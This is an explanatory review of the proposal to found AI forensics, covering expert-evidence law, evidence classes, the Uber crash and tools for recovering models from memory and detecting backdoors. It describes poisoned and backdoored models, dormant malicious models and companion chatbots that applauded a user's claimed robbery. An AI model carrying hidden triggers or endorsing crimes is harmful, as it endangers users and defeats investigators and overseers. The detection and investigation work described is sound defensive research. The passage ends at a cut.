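# Ibrahim Baggili and Vahid Behzadan's proposal to found AI forensics

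## What Baggili and Behzadan proposed, and the legal standard behind it

AI forensics is the investigation of artificial intelligence systems after a failure or an incident, to a standard that a court or regulator could accept. The term in this sense comes from *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, a short paper of December 2019 by Ibrahim Baggili and Vahid Behzadan, both then at the University of New Haven in Connecticut. They gave what they called the first working definition of the field, sorted the evidence an investigator would look for, and named three obstacles. They presented the paper at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety, in February 2020.

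Baggili directed the university's Cyber Forensics Research and Education Group and had published on what investigators can recover from smart watches, WhatsApp calls and cloud storage. Behzadan directed the university's Secure and Assured Intelligent Learning Lab and worked on the security of reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

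Baggili and Behzadan argued that organisations were putting AI into healthcare, cybersecurity and city infrastructure faster than safety researchers could learn to verify it. Safety research aimed mostly at prevention, and because prevention lagged behind adoption, they thought more failures in deployed systems were inevitable. After a serious failure, somebody has to work out what happened and in what order, whether anyone caused it on purpose, who is liable, and whether better care would have stopped it. Police and insurers may need answers that hold up in law. In 2019, engineers had tools for troubleshooting a model's design or training, and researchers in explainable AI were building methods for showing why a model reached a decision, which EU data protection law had encouraged. Neither group was producing evidence for a courtroom. In their workshop slides, Baggili and Behzadan called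 this "the need for autopsy", and they ended the talk's argument with "We are already late!"

Most of this is hard to dispute. Even if AI safety research is good, failures can be expected, since a very low failure rate adds up over enough deployments. The last step is weaker. A method invented for debugging may also serve in court if someone measures its error rate and the examiner can document how she handled the model. The argument therefore establishes only a need for validation and record-keeping around AI diagnostics, not for a new discipline, although founding one may be the way to get such tedious work done.

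### What digital forensics does

Baggili and Behzadan modeled the new field on digital forensics (they also call it cyber forensics), which deals with evidence from computers, phones and networks. They put acquisition, authentication and analysis at its core.

Suppose the police seize a laptop. Acquisition means copying the drive without changing it, usually through a device that blocks writing to the original. Authentication means showing that the copy is what the examiner says it is. She runs both drive and copy through a hash function, which turns any quantity of data into a short string of characters. If a single bit differs, the strings will almost certainly differ, so matching strings show a faithful copy. A written chain of custody records who held the evidence and what they did to it before and after this check. Analysis comes last, when the examiner recovers deleted files, reads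 logs and pieces together a timeline. A defence lawyer can attack any of the three steps, and even an excellent analysis carries little weight if somebody may have altered the drive.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

An examiner who wants to testify in the United States must also satisfy the law on expert evidence. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which a federal appeals court rejected the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a judge admits scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method behind it. Methods from a field that two people have just proposed are very unlikely to pass this test, because the field has no scientific community yet.

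In 1993 the Supreme Court dropped that test for the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit by families who blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects. Baggili and Behzadan build their proposal on the four factors from that ruling. To illustrate what each factor would demand, suppose an investigator says she can detect a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

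- **Testing.** Has anybody tried her method on models with known backdoors, and on clean ones?
- **Error rate.** How often does it accuse a clean model, and how often does it miss a bad one?
- **Publication.** Have other specialists reviewed the method in print?
- **Acceptance.** Do people in the relevant field generally rely on it?

The fourth factor is the old *Frye* question, which no longer decides admissibility alone. The Court also declined to treat the factors as a checklist, so a judge can still admit evidence from a method that is weak on one of them.

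Baggili and Behzadan get the order of the legal history wrong. They write that courts have adopted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence since 1993, and that the *Daubert* process resulted. Rule 702 had been in force since 1975, and the U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). According to the ruling's official summary, Rule 702 already governed expert testimony, and nothing in its text or drafting history makes general acceptance a precondition for admitting that testimony. The ruling is famous for making the trial judge a "gatekeeper" who screens experts for reliability, but the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, notes that the existing rules already pointed toward that role and that judges had excluded experts long before.

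The mistake does not weaken the proposal. Two changes to the rule since *Daubert*, one before the paper and one after it, matter more to anyone using the paper today. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code (2023), an amendment in 2000 responded to *Daubert* and later cases, including *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which extended the judge's screening from scientists to every kind of expert. *Kumho* is the closer precedent for AI forensics. It concerned a specialist who had examined a blown-out tyre and wanted to tell the jury why it failed, and the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony.

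The second amendment took effect on 1 December 2023. Many courts had been letting doubtful experts testify and leaving the jury to decide how much their methods were worth. The evidence committee's long-serving reporter explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the new text rejects this practice and requires whoever calls the expert to first persuade the judge, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that the testimony meets the rule's reliability requirements. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods to the facts of the case.

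That last requirement could be harder for an AI investigator to meet than any of the four factors in the 2019 paper. For example, if her backdoor detector has an excellent published record on image classifiers but the failed system is a language model, she still has to show that the method works on language models and that she used it properly.

### The definition and the five questions

Baggili and Behzadan define AI forensics as the "scientific and legal" tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence "pertaining to failures in AI-enabled systems". They adapted this from a definition of digital forensics that the field's first research workshop produced in 2001. They widened its scope from crimes and unauthorised actions to any failure, including an accident in which nobody broke a law. They also left out preservation and validation,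 which the older definition lists among the investigator's tasks. The omission is odd because their paper names authentication as part of the core of digital forensics.

An investigation would try to answer five questions:

1. Which events and conditions led to the failure, and in what sequence?
2. Did somebody cause it maliciously?
3. Who is responsible?
4. Could anyone have prevented it?
5. Where did it happen? (The slides explain "where" as the stage or component at fault.)

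Baggili and Behzadan then divide the evidence into four classes by source: training, the hardware and software platform, the surrounding application, and the model itself.

The five questions differ in kind. An examiner can answer the first and the fifth from traces, and one could conceivably measure how often her method answers them correctly. Malice depends on what someone intended, and a tampered dataset is at best a clue to that. Prevention requires a judgement about events that never happened. Responsibility depends on duties set by contracts and statutes, and a reading of a contract has no error rate. Baggili and Behzadan say that AI forensics would resolve all five "in compliance with the Daubert process", but that claim is too strong for at least the third.

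### Other things called AI forensics

Baggili and Behzadan use "AI forensics" to mean the investigation of AI systems themselves. Many forensic specialists would take the term to mean using AI as an investigator's tool, for instance to sort through a million seized photographs. Baggili and Behzadan mention that use but set it aside.

American rule-makers have spent the past few years on a related problem, the use of AI as a source of evidence. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach her conclusion. An investigator who uses one model to read another's logs must therefore be ready to defend both her own reasoning and the tool. The rules leave a gap for AI output that reaches the court without an expert. For example, a company's technician might print out what an automated monitor flagged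 without knowing how the monitor works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability tests to such output, and the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.

Public comment on the proposal was mixed, and in May 2026 the committee held it back for revision and further study. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the published version is finished. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), he proposes instead treating what an AI "told" a witness as a form of hearsay. The outcome matters little for AI forensics in the 2019 sense, as long as the investigator testifies in person as an expert.

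A European non-profit is also called AI Forensics. It took the name in 2023 after seven years as Tracking Exposed. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, it audits the algorithms of large platforms such as TikTok, YouTube and Amazon from outside, using automated accounts that imitate users, scraped pages and data that users donate. In one project, it worked with AlgorithmWatch to put election questions to Microsoft's Bing Chat and found factual errors in a third of the answers. It shares more than a name with the academic proposal, since it is concerned about the integrity of its data and its director has testified before a commission of the French Senate. But it looks for patterns of harm in services that are running as usual and writes chiefly for regulators and the press, while Baggili and Behzadan had in mind reconstructing a particular failure for people who may sue each other over it.

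### A branch of AI safety or of digital forensics?

The paper's abstract calls AI forensics a new discipline "under AI safety", but the next page calls it "a subfield of digital forensics". A field can belong to both, but the classification matters under *Daubert* because general acceptance means acceptance in the relevant scientific community, and someone has to decide which community that is. Machine learning researchers tend to accept a method that does well on a benchmark. Forensic examiners will also want to know whether a second examiner gets the same result from the same evidence, and who had access to the file in the meantime. A new technique could easily satisfy the researchers but not the examiners. AI forensics fits more naturally within digital forensics, which is the source of the paper's definition, legal test and most of its vocabulary. The motive comes from AI safety, as did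 the audience at the workshop.

Baggili and Behzadan also ask for more certainty than any court requires. They call, in the abstract and again in the conclusion, for findings that are "scientifically indisputable". In *Daubert* the U.S. Supreme Court held that scientific knowledge must be more than subjective belief or unsupported speculation, but that it need not be certain, since arguably science contains no certainties. If certainty were required, the error-rate factor would be pointless. Someone who took "indisputable" literally would have to reject a detection method with a measured error rate of three per cent, even though a measured rate is what a judge hopes to see. An expert who promised indisputable findings would also be easy to challenge on cross-examination.

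The word is probably only rhetoric. Baggili and Behzadan ask for ways to quantify uncertainty when investigators use an approximate copy of a model they cannot open, so that the analysis stays legally sound. Their proposal should be held to the *Daubert* standard. That standard is demanding enough, since it considers error rates and the paper gives none for the techniques it lists.

### Two communities that do not meet

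The paper's third obstacle is a disconnect between AI safety researchers and forensic scientists, who Baggili and Behzadan say were not working together. They call it one of the biggest challenges. As evidence, they cite a survey in which 67% of digital forensic practitioners "disagreed, agreed or were neutral" about their own competence in data science. As worded, the figure shows almost nothing, because it combines people who thought themselves competent with people who did not, and leaves out only those with strong views either way.

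The survey, *A Practitioner Survey Exploring the Value of Forensic Tools* (Sanchez, Grajeda and colleagues, 2019), covered 106 people who investigate child sexual abuse material. Baggili was a co-author. Of the 100 who answered the question on competence, 99% felt competent in digital forensics and 75% in computer science. For data science, the most common answer, at 41%, was neutral. Perhaps the 67% was meant to include everyone who disagreed or was neutral, in which case about 26% disagreed and a third felt competent. That would be reasonable evidence of a skills gap.

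Even so, the figure would be uncertain. Presenting the results of *A Practitioner Survey Exploring Forensic Tools For Investigating Child Sexual Abuse Material* at a conference, Sanchez described the same 41% as "not competent", a harsher reading than a neutral answer supports. An audience member who worked for an AI security company suggested that the term "data science" scares people, so few dare to claim competence in it. If so, some respondents understated their competence out of modesty.

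More importantly, the survey didn't measure collaboration between the two fields. Most respondents were forensic examiners in state and local government, and their opinions of their own data skills aren't evidence of whether two groups of academics write papers together. A count of joint publications, or of people who attend both fields' conferences, would have been better evidence. The claim may well have been true in 2019, and a forensic scientist and a machine learning researcher who had just started working together were in a good position to notice how unusual that was. But their word is the only support for it, and their workshop slides omit it, listing only the difficulty of explaining AI decisions and the possibility that criminals will tamper with the evidence.

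## Evidence from training, hardware and the surrounding software

Baggili and Behzadan list four classes of evidence, three of which lie outside the model: training, the hardware and software platform (which they call the substrate) and the surrounding application.

### Training

A machine learning system adjusts itself to score well on an objective that its designers wrote down, and Baggili and Behzadan call a badly specified objective a major cause of failure. For example, if the designers of a delivery robot reward speed and forget to penalise collisions, the robot may learn to drive into things to save time. Nobody has tampered with the robot in this case, so the investigator's best evidence is the objective itself and the settings of the training algorithm. The investigator would also want to know how a reinforcement learning system explored its options and what the developers did to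 stop the model from fitting its examples too closely, because poor choices there can produce a model that fails when conditions change. These records help explain what led to the failure and at which stage it arose. They may also help show whether it could have been prevented, for instance if the engineers discussed a collision penalty and then dropped it.

Training data can be faulty by accident or by design. A model trained on data from adult patients may do badly on children, or an attacker may have poisoned the data by altering it to change how the trained model behaves. Baggili and Behzadan ask for the dataset, a description of how the developers compiled it, and its modification history. The history is probably the most valuable, because it can link a change to a user account and a date. Without it, an investigator who finds mislabelled records can't easily tell sabotage from an annotator's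 mistake.

Reinforcement learning systems often have no fixed dataset and learn by acting in a training environment, such as a driving simulator. The simulator may not include rain, or somebody may have altered it. Here too, Baggili and Behzadan want the environment and a record of changes to it as evidence.

### Hardware, sensors and logs

Baggili and Behzadan concede that examining the substrate is essentially ordinary digital forensics of disks, memory and network traffic. They add that cosmic rays can flip single bits in a processor or memory, potentially causing significant failures. In a robot, a damaged or sabotaged actuator, such as a motor, can mislead the system about the effects of its own actions, so the condition of sensors and actuators is also evidence.

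Substrate evidence is most useful for locating the failure, since a sound model on a faulty machine can look like a bad model. Signs of a break-in can also help show whether someone acted maliciously. A flipped bit would be hard to prove, because restarting the program normally replaces the corrupted copy in memory with a clean one from the disk. An examiner would more often reach this explanation by ruling out the others.

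Application evidence comes mainly from logs. Many products send queries to an AI service through a programming interface (API), and the usage logs may show that someone tried to manipulate the system or that the product garbled the data before sending it. Authentication logs record who signed in, and file system logs record what changed on the machine. Log entries are usually timestamped, so they are the natural source for reconstructing the sequence of events. They can also help establish whether someone acted maliciously and who was responsible.

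Ordinary tools can recover much of this evidence. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) covers programs that run language models on a person's own computer. The researchers searched disk images with Autopsy, a standard open-source forensic program, and recovered deleted database records with an existing commercial tool. They wrote their own scripts for chat logs and one type of model file. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an AI agent that uses software tools and runs scheduled tasks. Its session files hold the full history of conversations and tool use. OpenClaw also writes short-lived logs to a temporary folder. Many Linux systems empty that folder on restart, so an examiner who switches the machine off too early may lose them.

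### A hospital model that starts giving bad advice

In *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (2022), Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, again including Baggili, worked through a hypothetical case that requires all of this evidence. A hospital uses a model to decide from a patient's age, symptoms, history and test results whether to operate or keep the patient under observation. The model helps the staff make good decisions at first, but it suddenly starts making bad ones, and several patients die. The investigator considers three malicious explanations and three benign ones.

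| Explanation | Label | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the model | Malicious | A download command in the system logs or network traces, and a new model file |
| Someone poisoned the model gradually | Malicious | A series of model versions that get worse, and altered training records |
| The model was malicious all along, but dormant | Malicious | No recent change to model or software, and bad advice only for patients whose records share some feature |
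| An update to a software library caused the fault | Benign | An update just before the trouble, and good advice again once the old version is back |
| A code change broke the preparation of patient data | Benign | A recent code change, after which the same patient record reaches the model in a different form |
| New input features made the model less accurate | Benign | A planned retraining, and worse results on old test cases |

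Edwards and colleagues give a distinctive trace only for replacement. That trace is a command such as "git clone" in the logs, which might lead to the replacement's source code. For the other cases they offer general advice, such as finding out where the model is hosted, who has access to it and when the file last changed. The other entries in the right-hand column are inferences from how such software works.

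The investigator could narrow the list quickly if the hospital had kept a trusted record of the original model file. If the file is unchanged, she can set aside replacement, poisoning and new features, since each would alter it. She could then restore the old library and the old code, one at a time, and rerun the logged patient cases. If the advice becomes good again, she has very likely found the cause. If it doesn't, dormant malicious behavior in the original model becomes a serious possibility. If the file did change, she needs the release records and the earlier versions. Gradual poisoning doesn't easily explain a sudden collapse, although an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor and trigger it later.

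The list omits some possible explanations. The patients may have changed, for instance, because the hospital opened a new ward or bought a scanner that reports results differently. Neither the model nor the software would then be at fault in the usual sense. Edwards and colleagues also recommend testing the logged inputs for adversarial samples (inputs crafted to fool a model), but none of their six explanations involves such an attack.

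The labels are also uncertain, because a technician can install the wrong model by mistake and an attacker can hide malicious code in a library update. The traces in the table would identify the mechanism, but the investigator would still need evidence about a person to establish malice. Because the hospital is imaginary, the case can't show how often an investigator would pick the right explanation. Edwards and colleagues say that the exact methods still need to be established and leave each explanation to future work.

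### Chatbot records on a phone

Research on application evidence has progressed further. By 2026 Baggili was at Louisiana State University, where he and three co-authors examined six AI companion apps: Replika, Kindroid, Character.AI, Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI. For *Ex Machina* (Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues, 2026), they installed the apps on an emulated Android phone, intercepted the traffic between each app and its servers, and copied the phone's data.

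Four of the apps stored conversations on the phone in plain text. Character.AI and Kindroid kept theirs on a server, but both left login tokens on the phone. Comeaux and colleagues used these tokens to request the conversations as the app would. Kindroid encrypted some of its local files with the user's ID as the password, which gave little protection because the ID was also on the phone.

Deleting data often failed to remove it. When a user deleted a Replika account, the app wiped its main database, but complete conversations remained in crash logs. In Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI, deleted chats remained in a file that the database uses to record pending changes. Linky.AI started a new conversation and kept the old one. Only the two apps with server storage made deleted messages inaccessible, and Comeaux and colleagues could not check whether Character.AI kept backups.

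To test their extraction tool, they posed as a user and asked each app whether to rob a convenience store. Every app advised against it. When they said the robbery had succeeded, the responses ranged from relief that the user was safe to outright support. The tool recovered message histories from all six apps.

This is evidence of what an examiner can recover, although the conditions were favourable. The researchers had full administrator access to the emulated phone, which an examiner with a locked handset may lack, and they tested no iPhones. They exchanged only a small set of messages with each app. They also reported success by app rather than the share of messages recovered, so the study doesn't provide the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*.

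### The trouble with "failures"

A detective who recovers the robbery conversation is investigating a person, and the app may have worked as its makers intended. The 2019 definition covers only failures, so it seems to exclude many of the uses of Baggili's own later study.

In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general terms, pointing out that the definition leaves out AI that served as a tool for a crime without failing. The objection is correct. Even if a chatbot that applauds a robbery has failed, a language model that writes polite business letters for a fraudster has not, and stretching "failure" to cover every harmful use would make the word meaningless.

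Staeves and colleagues instead describe AI forensics as the study of how investigations change when AI systems are involved in a crime. Their definition also has a gap because, taken literally, it excludes the case of the hospital whose library update went wrong, which the 2019 definition easily covers. A workable definition would cover both failures and crimes.

### The Forensic AI Life Cycle

Staeves and colleagues, at the universities of Augsburg and Bochum, also depart from the 2019 classes, which sort evidence by what is being examined. Their Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC) sorts it by the stage at which it originates. They started from 20 published models of how organisations build AI, collected the artifacts (traces that may serve as evidence) that each step produces, and regrouped the steps into seven stages. They left the stages in no fixed order because an investigator with a flow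 chart might look only at the step where she thinks the crime occurred.

| FALC stage | Typical evidence | 2019 classes that Staeves and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, audits, test results, version history | None |
| Data acquisition | Raw data, access logs, purchase records | Dataset, environment, substrate |
| Data preparation | Cleaned data, processing scripts | Dataset, environment, substrate |
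| Model development | Trained model, saved intermediate versions, training settings | Training process, substrate, model |
| Model integration | Source code, input checks, output filters | Application |
| Deployment | Packaged software, hosting agreements | None |
| Use | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, logs | Substrate, application, model |

The empty deployment row understates what the older scheme covers. Baggili and Behzadan define the substrate as the platform that hosts the AI, which sounds like deployment, and they mention models replaced in the supply chain. The empty governance row is closer to a real omission, because the 2019 paper covers how a dataset was compiled and changed but not a company's safety policy or an auditor's report.

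Staeves and colleagues then rate how well existing forensic techniques can obtain and analyze the evidence. Their table has 20 rows, each matching a question an investigator might ask with the artifacts that could help answer it. Established techniques can obtain the evidence in 16 rows and would need adapting in three. In the remaining row, the investigator is expected to have the evidence already. For analysis, established techniques suffice in only six rows, while three rows need adapted techniques and 11 need techniques that don't yet exist.

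In the hospital case, Edwards and colleagues had a specific trace for only one explanation, that the model may have been replaced during deployment. Staeves and colleagues say investigators can already detect such replacements. Poisoning is harder to investigate. Nobody can read a huge dataset in full, and current anomaly detection is too unreliable, so finding altered records requires better automated searches. Predicting how those records would affect the trained model requires entirely new methods. Investigators can determine what an AI agent such as OpenClaw did, but they have no established way to link its actions to the user's instructions.

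Staeves and colleagues therefore advise starting with governance documents and treating the model as a last resort. That seems sensible for an investigator with a deadline, but it could mislead her if the documents describe a design the engineers had abandoned months earlier. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements. They did not run the techniques on test cases, so a rating of "established" doesn't mean that anyone has measured a technique's error rate on AI evidence.

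### The Uber crash

Staeves and colleagues tested FALC on a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings the following year.

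According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to predict that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because the company feared false alarms. After that second, the car could not avoid a crash within the braking limits Uber had set, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

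The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing causes, and traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video recordings of their behaviour. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

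Several of the 2019 classes would have been useful here. Technicians had calibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no sensor or system failure, which is substrate evidence against a hardware fault. The recorded classifications supply the sequence of events. On prevention, Uber reran the crash data on software from September 2018 and reported that the newer version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Uber ran the simulation itself on software it had revised with this crash in mind, and the result doesn't show what a careful company would have built by March. The NTSB's simpler answer was that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

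Staeves and colleagues went through the investigation's public file and listed 30 artifacts related to the AI system. Of these, 26 fall under governance and quality assurance:

- 20 policies and procedures, on matters such as phone use, fatigue, hiring and operator training
- three pieces of technical documentation
- two audits that followed the crash
- one record of earlier crashes in the fleet

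The other four belong to the use stage and consist of sensor data, video and the system's outputs. One of the governance items, a description of the sensors, also counts under model integration. Data acquisition, data preparation, model development and deployment have no entries.

The 2019 scheme has no class for the policies and audits, though the findings about Uber's safety culture depend on such evidence. An investigator who stuck to the four classes could have reconstructed the last six seconds in detail but learned little about why a distracted operator was alone in the car. Two of the five questions, on responsibility and prevention, can hardly be answered without this evidence. A fifth class for the organisation's own records would fix this.

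The numbers deserve less weight because every item on the list counts equally, so a seat belt policy counts as much as the second-by-second log showing how the system misidentified Herzberg. Staeves and colleagues admit that some items are only loosely connected to the AI. The NTSB routinely collects company policies because its job is to improve safety, whereas police investigating a poisoned dataset would compile a very different list.

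The case is also a poor test of FALC. Staeves and colleagues chose it partly because it "exercises different stages across the life cycle", but their list leaves four of the seven stages empty. Every item fit a category, which is unsurprising because one category covers any document about how a company is supposed to do things. They acknowledge that a single case shows that the model can be applied but doesn't show that its catalogue is complete.

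They also chose the case because, in their words, the investigators "determined the responsibility" of both Uber and the operator. But the NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages from the accident. A court handled the operator's criminal case separately, and it ended in a plea agreement. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

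## Examining the model itself

Baggili and Behzadan's fourth class, model forensics, covers cases where the training records, hardware and logs all look sound and investigators suspect the model. They were mainly concerned with models that had been manipulated or swapped between developer and user, and with models built to do harm. Staeves and colleagues, who think most analysis of AI evidence needs new or adapted techniques, would examine the model itself only as a last resort.

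### The five parts of model forensics

| Part | Question | Method suggested in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Is this the model that the developer released? | Compare hashes or look for a watermark |
| Identification and extraction | How does a model behave if nobody can open it? | Build an approximate copy from its inputs and outputs |
| Ballistics | What type of model is it, and which tools and people made it? | None |
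| Performance | What happened inside the model as it reached its decision? | Record internal values |
| Malware | Does the model hide harmful behaviour, and did someone intend it? | Recreate the conditions in a simulation and watch |

**Authentication.** A watermark is a quirk deliberately built into a model. In one scheme that Edwards and colleagues describe, the developer adds specially made examples to the training data and gives them labels she chooses. A model that returns those labels for those examples is probably hers. Baggili and Behzadan preferred hashes, because few developers used watermarks and an attacker might tamper with or forge them. But a hash shows only whether two files are identical, and a model that keeps learning after release gets a new hash with every update. A watermark might survive those updates. However, this kind works like a backdoor, with a secret input producing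 a preset output, so a test for backdoors might flag an honest developer's watermark.

**Identification and extraction.** The copy, or surrogate model, is only approximate. It may behave like the original on ordinary inputs but differently on the one that caused the accident. Backdoors are especially easy to miss because an examiner who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to send it, and without it the copy doesn't learn the response.

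**Ballistics** takes its name from matching bullets to guns. Edwards and colleagues trace forensic ballistics to an 1835 case in which matching a bullet to a suspect's mould led to a confession. They found that most model files contain, in plain text near the start, the name of the framework, the software toolkit used to build the model. The developer is much harder to identify. Investigators can sometimes recognise the author of malicious software by programming style, but a model file contains none of the programmer's code.

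**Performance.** Baggili and Behzadan cite a method that detects backdoors from activations, the values that a network computes internally for each input. Poisoned and genuine examples may get the same label through different internal computations, so the activations for that label split into two groups. The examiner needs both the model's internals and the training data. In reinforcement learning, she could look at the system's estimates of how good each action would be. If a delivery robot's estimate for driving into a wall was high, the fault probably lies in what it learned. If the estimate was low and the robot hit the wall anyway, she should check the motors.

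Security analysts run suspicious programs in an isolated environment to see what they do, and Baggili and Behzadan suggest doing the same with models. This works well if the logs contain the input that preceded the failure. Otherwise the tests may never include the input that triggers it, so a run without problems is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Recovering a model from memory

To examine the model directly, an investigator has to get hold of it, and the copy on disk may be the wrong one. Apple's Face ID, for instance, retrains on new pictures of its owner, so each phone ends up with its own model. The stored file may also be encrypted, or the device may load the model from a server in another country. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, therefore presented a tool that recovers the model from the computer's working memory. It works in four steps:

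1. The examiner makes a memory image, a copy of everything in working memory at one moment. She makes another of the graphics processor's memory, which often holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
2. The tool finds the running Python program and searches Python's own list of objects for one that looks like a neural network. This object gives the name, type and shape of each layer.
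3. The graphics memory holds the weights as long runs of unlabelled numbers. The tool uses the layer descriptions and the addresses in main memory to work out where each layer's weights begin and end. It discards leftovers from earlier computations.
4. On the examiner's own computer, the tool builds an empty network of the same shape and fills in the weights. She can then run the model.

The researchers tested five network designs on three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks. The tool recovered all 30 models in full, the largest with about 95 million weights. Each model was as accurate after recovery as before. Recovery took between just over a minute and almost six hours.

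They also took ten snapshots each of two models that were still learning, and fed the models poisoned images partway through. The backdoor remained after the models had gone back to clean data, so an investigator may find a backdoor long after the attacker has stopped.

The researchers worked in favourable conditions, copying the memory of a running laboratory computer. A wrecked car may have lost power, which normally erases its working memory. Even an examiner who arrives in time can't make a second copy of the same moment. She can hash her copy to show that nobody altered it later, but she has no original to compare it with, whereas with a seized disk she would.

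### A simulated car crash

Oygenblik and colleagues then simulated an investigation. A self-driving car whose model keeps learning on the road misreads a traffic sign and crashes, and two investigators, Alice and Bob, look for a backdoor. Bob runs a black-box test called AEVA, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Alice recovers the model and runs a white-box test called Neural Cleanse, which needs the model's internals. For each type of sign, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest alteration that would make the model classify any picture as that sign. If one type needs an unusually small alteration, the model probably has a backdoor for that type.

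The researchers prepared 32 models. Of these, 24 were trained on poisoned images and eight were clean. Every backdoor made the model classify an image as a speed limit sign.

| | White-box test | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found in the 24 poisoned models | 24 | 0 |
| False backdoors reported | 4 | 0 |
| Average running time | About 1.5 hours, plus up to 6 hours for recovery | About 50 hours |

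Oygenblik and colleagues report 32 correct detections, but only 24 models had a backdoor. They also say the black-box test is two orders of magnitude slower, though by their reported times it is about 34 times slower.

The white-box result is good, but 24 models are too few for a reliable error rate, one of the *Daubert* factors. A test that misses one backdoor in ten would still find all 24 about 8% of the time. The clean models matter just as much, because they show how often the test would falsely implicate a developer. The results list no backdoors in the eight clean models, but they give no running times for those models either, so it isn't clear that anyone ran the tests on them. The researchers tried only one black-box method, so its failure doesn't show that the black-box approach fails in general.

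Even a real backdoor may not have caused the crash. In nine of the 24 poisoned models, the trigger worked less than 13% of the time, and in one it worked only 1.3% of the time. Alice therefore searches the streets near the crash for a sign that carries the trigger, and shows photographs of it to the recovered model. Baggili and Behzadan recommended this replay, and it is her best evidence because it connects the backdoor to the scene of the crash.

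She should be careful with the numbers, though. In Oygenblik and colleagues' results, 98.1% is one model's ordinary accuracy, and no trigger has that success rate. Yet they suggest she could testify that the car will misbehave 98.1% of the time when the trigger is on a sign.

### Matching a model to its ancestor

AI Psychiatry recovers a model's weights and the arrangement of its layers but not the code the developer wrote for unusual layers, so an examiner often can't rerun a customised model. Zen, a tool described in *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026), fills this gap by also recovering the compiled Python code from the memory image.

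In the worked example, a drone's software contained 59,054 functions, and Zen identified the 342 that belonged to the model. It compared the model's structure and code with a library of well-known public models, called base models, and found the closest match, YOLOv5, which detects objects in pictures. It then listed the differences and patched them into a fresh copy of YOLOv5, giving the examiner a working duplicate of the drone's model.

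Zen is a working form of model ballistics, and it named the correct base model for all 21 models in the test. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the correct base was always in the library. Seven of the 21 were the library's base models, and the other 14 were derivatives of those seven. Derivatives' similarity scores with their true base ranged from just under 0.5 to 0.97, on a scale that ends at 1, while one wrong pairing reached 0.35. The researchers don't say how low a score must be before the examiner should answer "none of these", and they didn't test a model whose base was missing from the library.

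The duplicates performed as well as the originals, apart from tiny differences in one family of small language models. The researchers had no original test data for the Llama language models, so they used 100 samples of web text and checked by hand whether the output was reasonable, a method that would catch a broken model but not subtle damage.

Zen ignores the values of the weights, so a high score shows that two models share a design and code, not that somebody copied a trained model. For example, Zen matches Llama 3 to Llama 2, even though Meta trained them separately. In a mock licence dispute, Oygenblik and colleagues matched YOLOv10, from Tsinghua University, to YOLOv8, from the company Ultralytics, with a code similarity of 0.92, but they also describe YOLOv10 as a legitimate extension of YOLOv8. The score could help Ultralytics prove that someone had reused its code, but a court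 would still have to decide whether the licence allowed it.

Lineage doesn't identify a person either. Anyone can download YOLOv5, so knowing that a drone's model descends from it rules out hardly any suspects. Baggili and Behzadan wanted ballistics to reveal both the tools and the individuals behind a model, but Zen helps only with the tools. An examiner has to go back to user accounts, purchase records and the history of the dataset to identify the individuals.

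Both prototypes work only on Python programs, but many small devices run compiled models. *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, addresses these models by analysing the compiled program as it runs.

### Was the model built to do harm?

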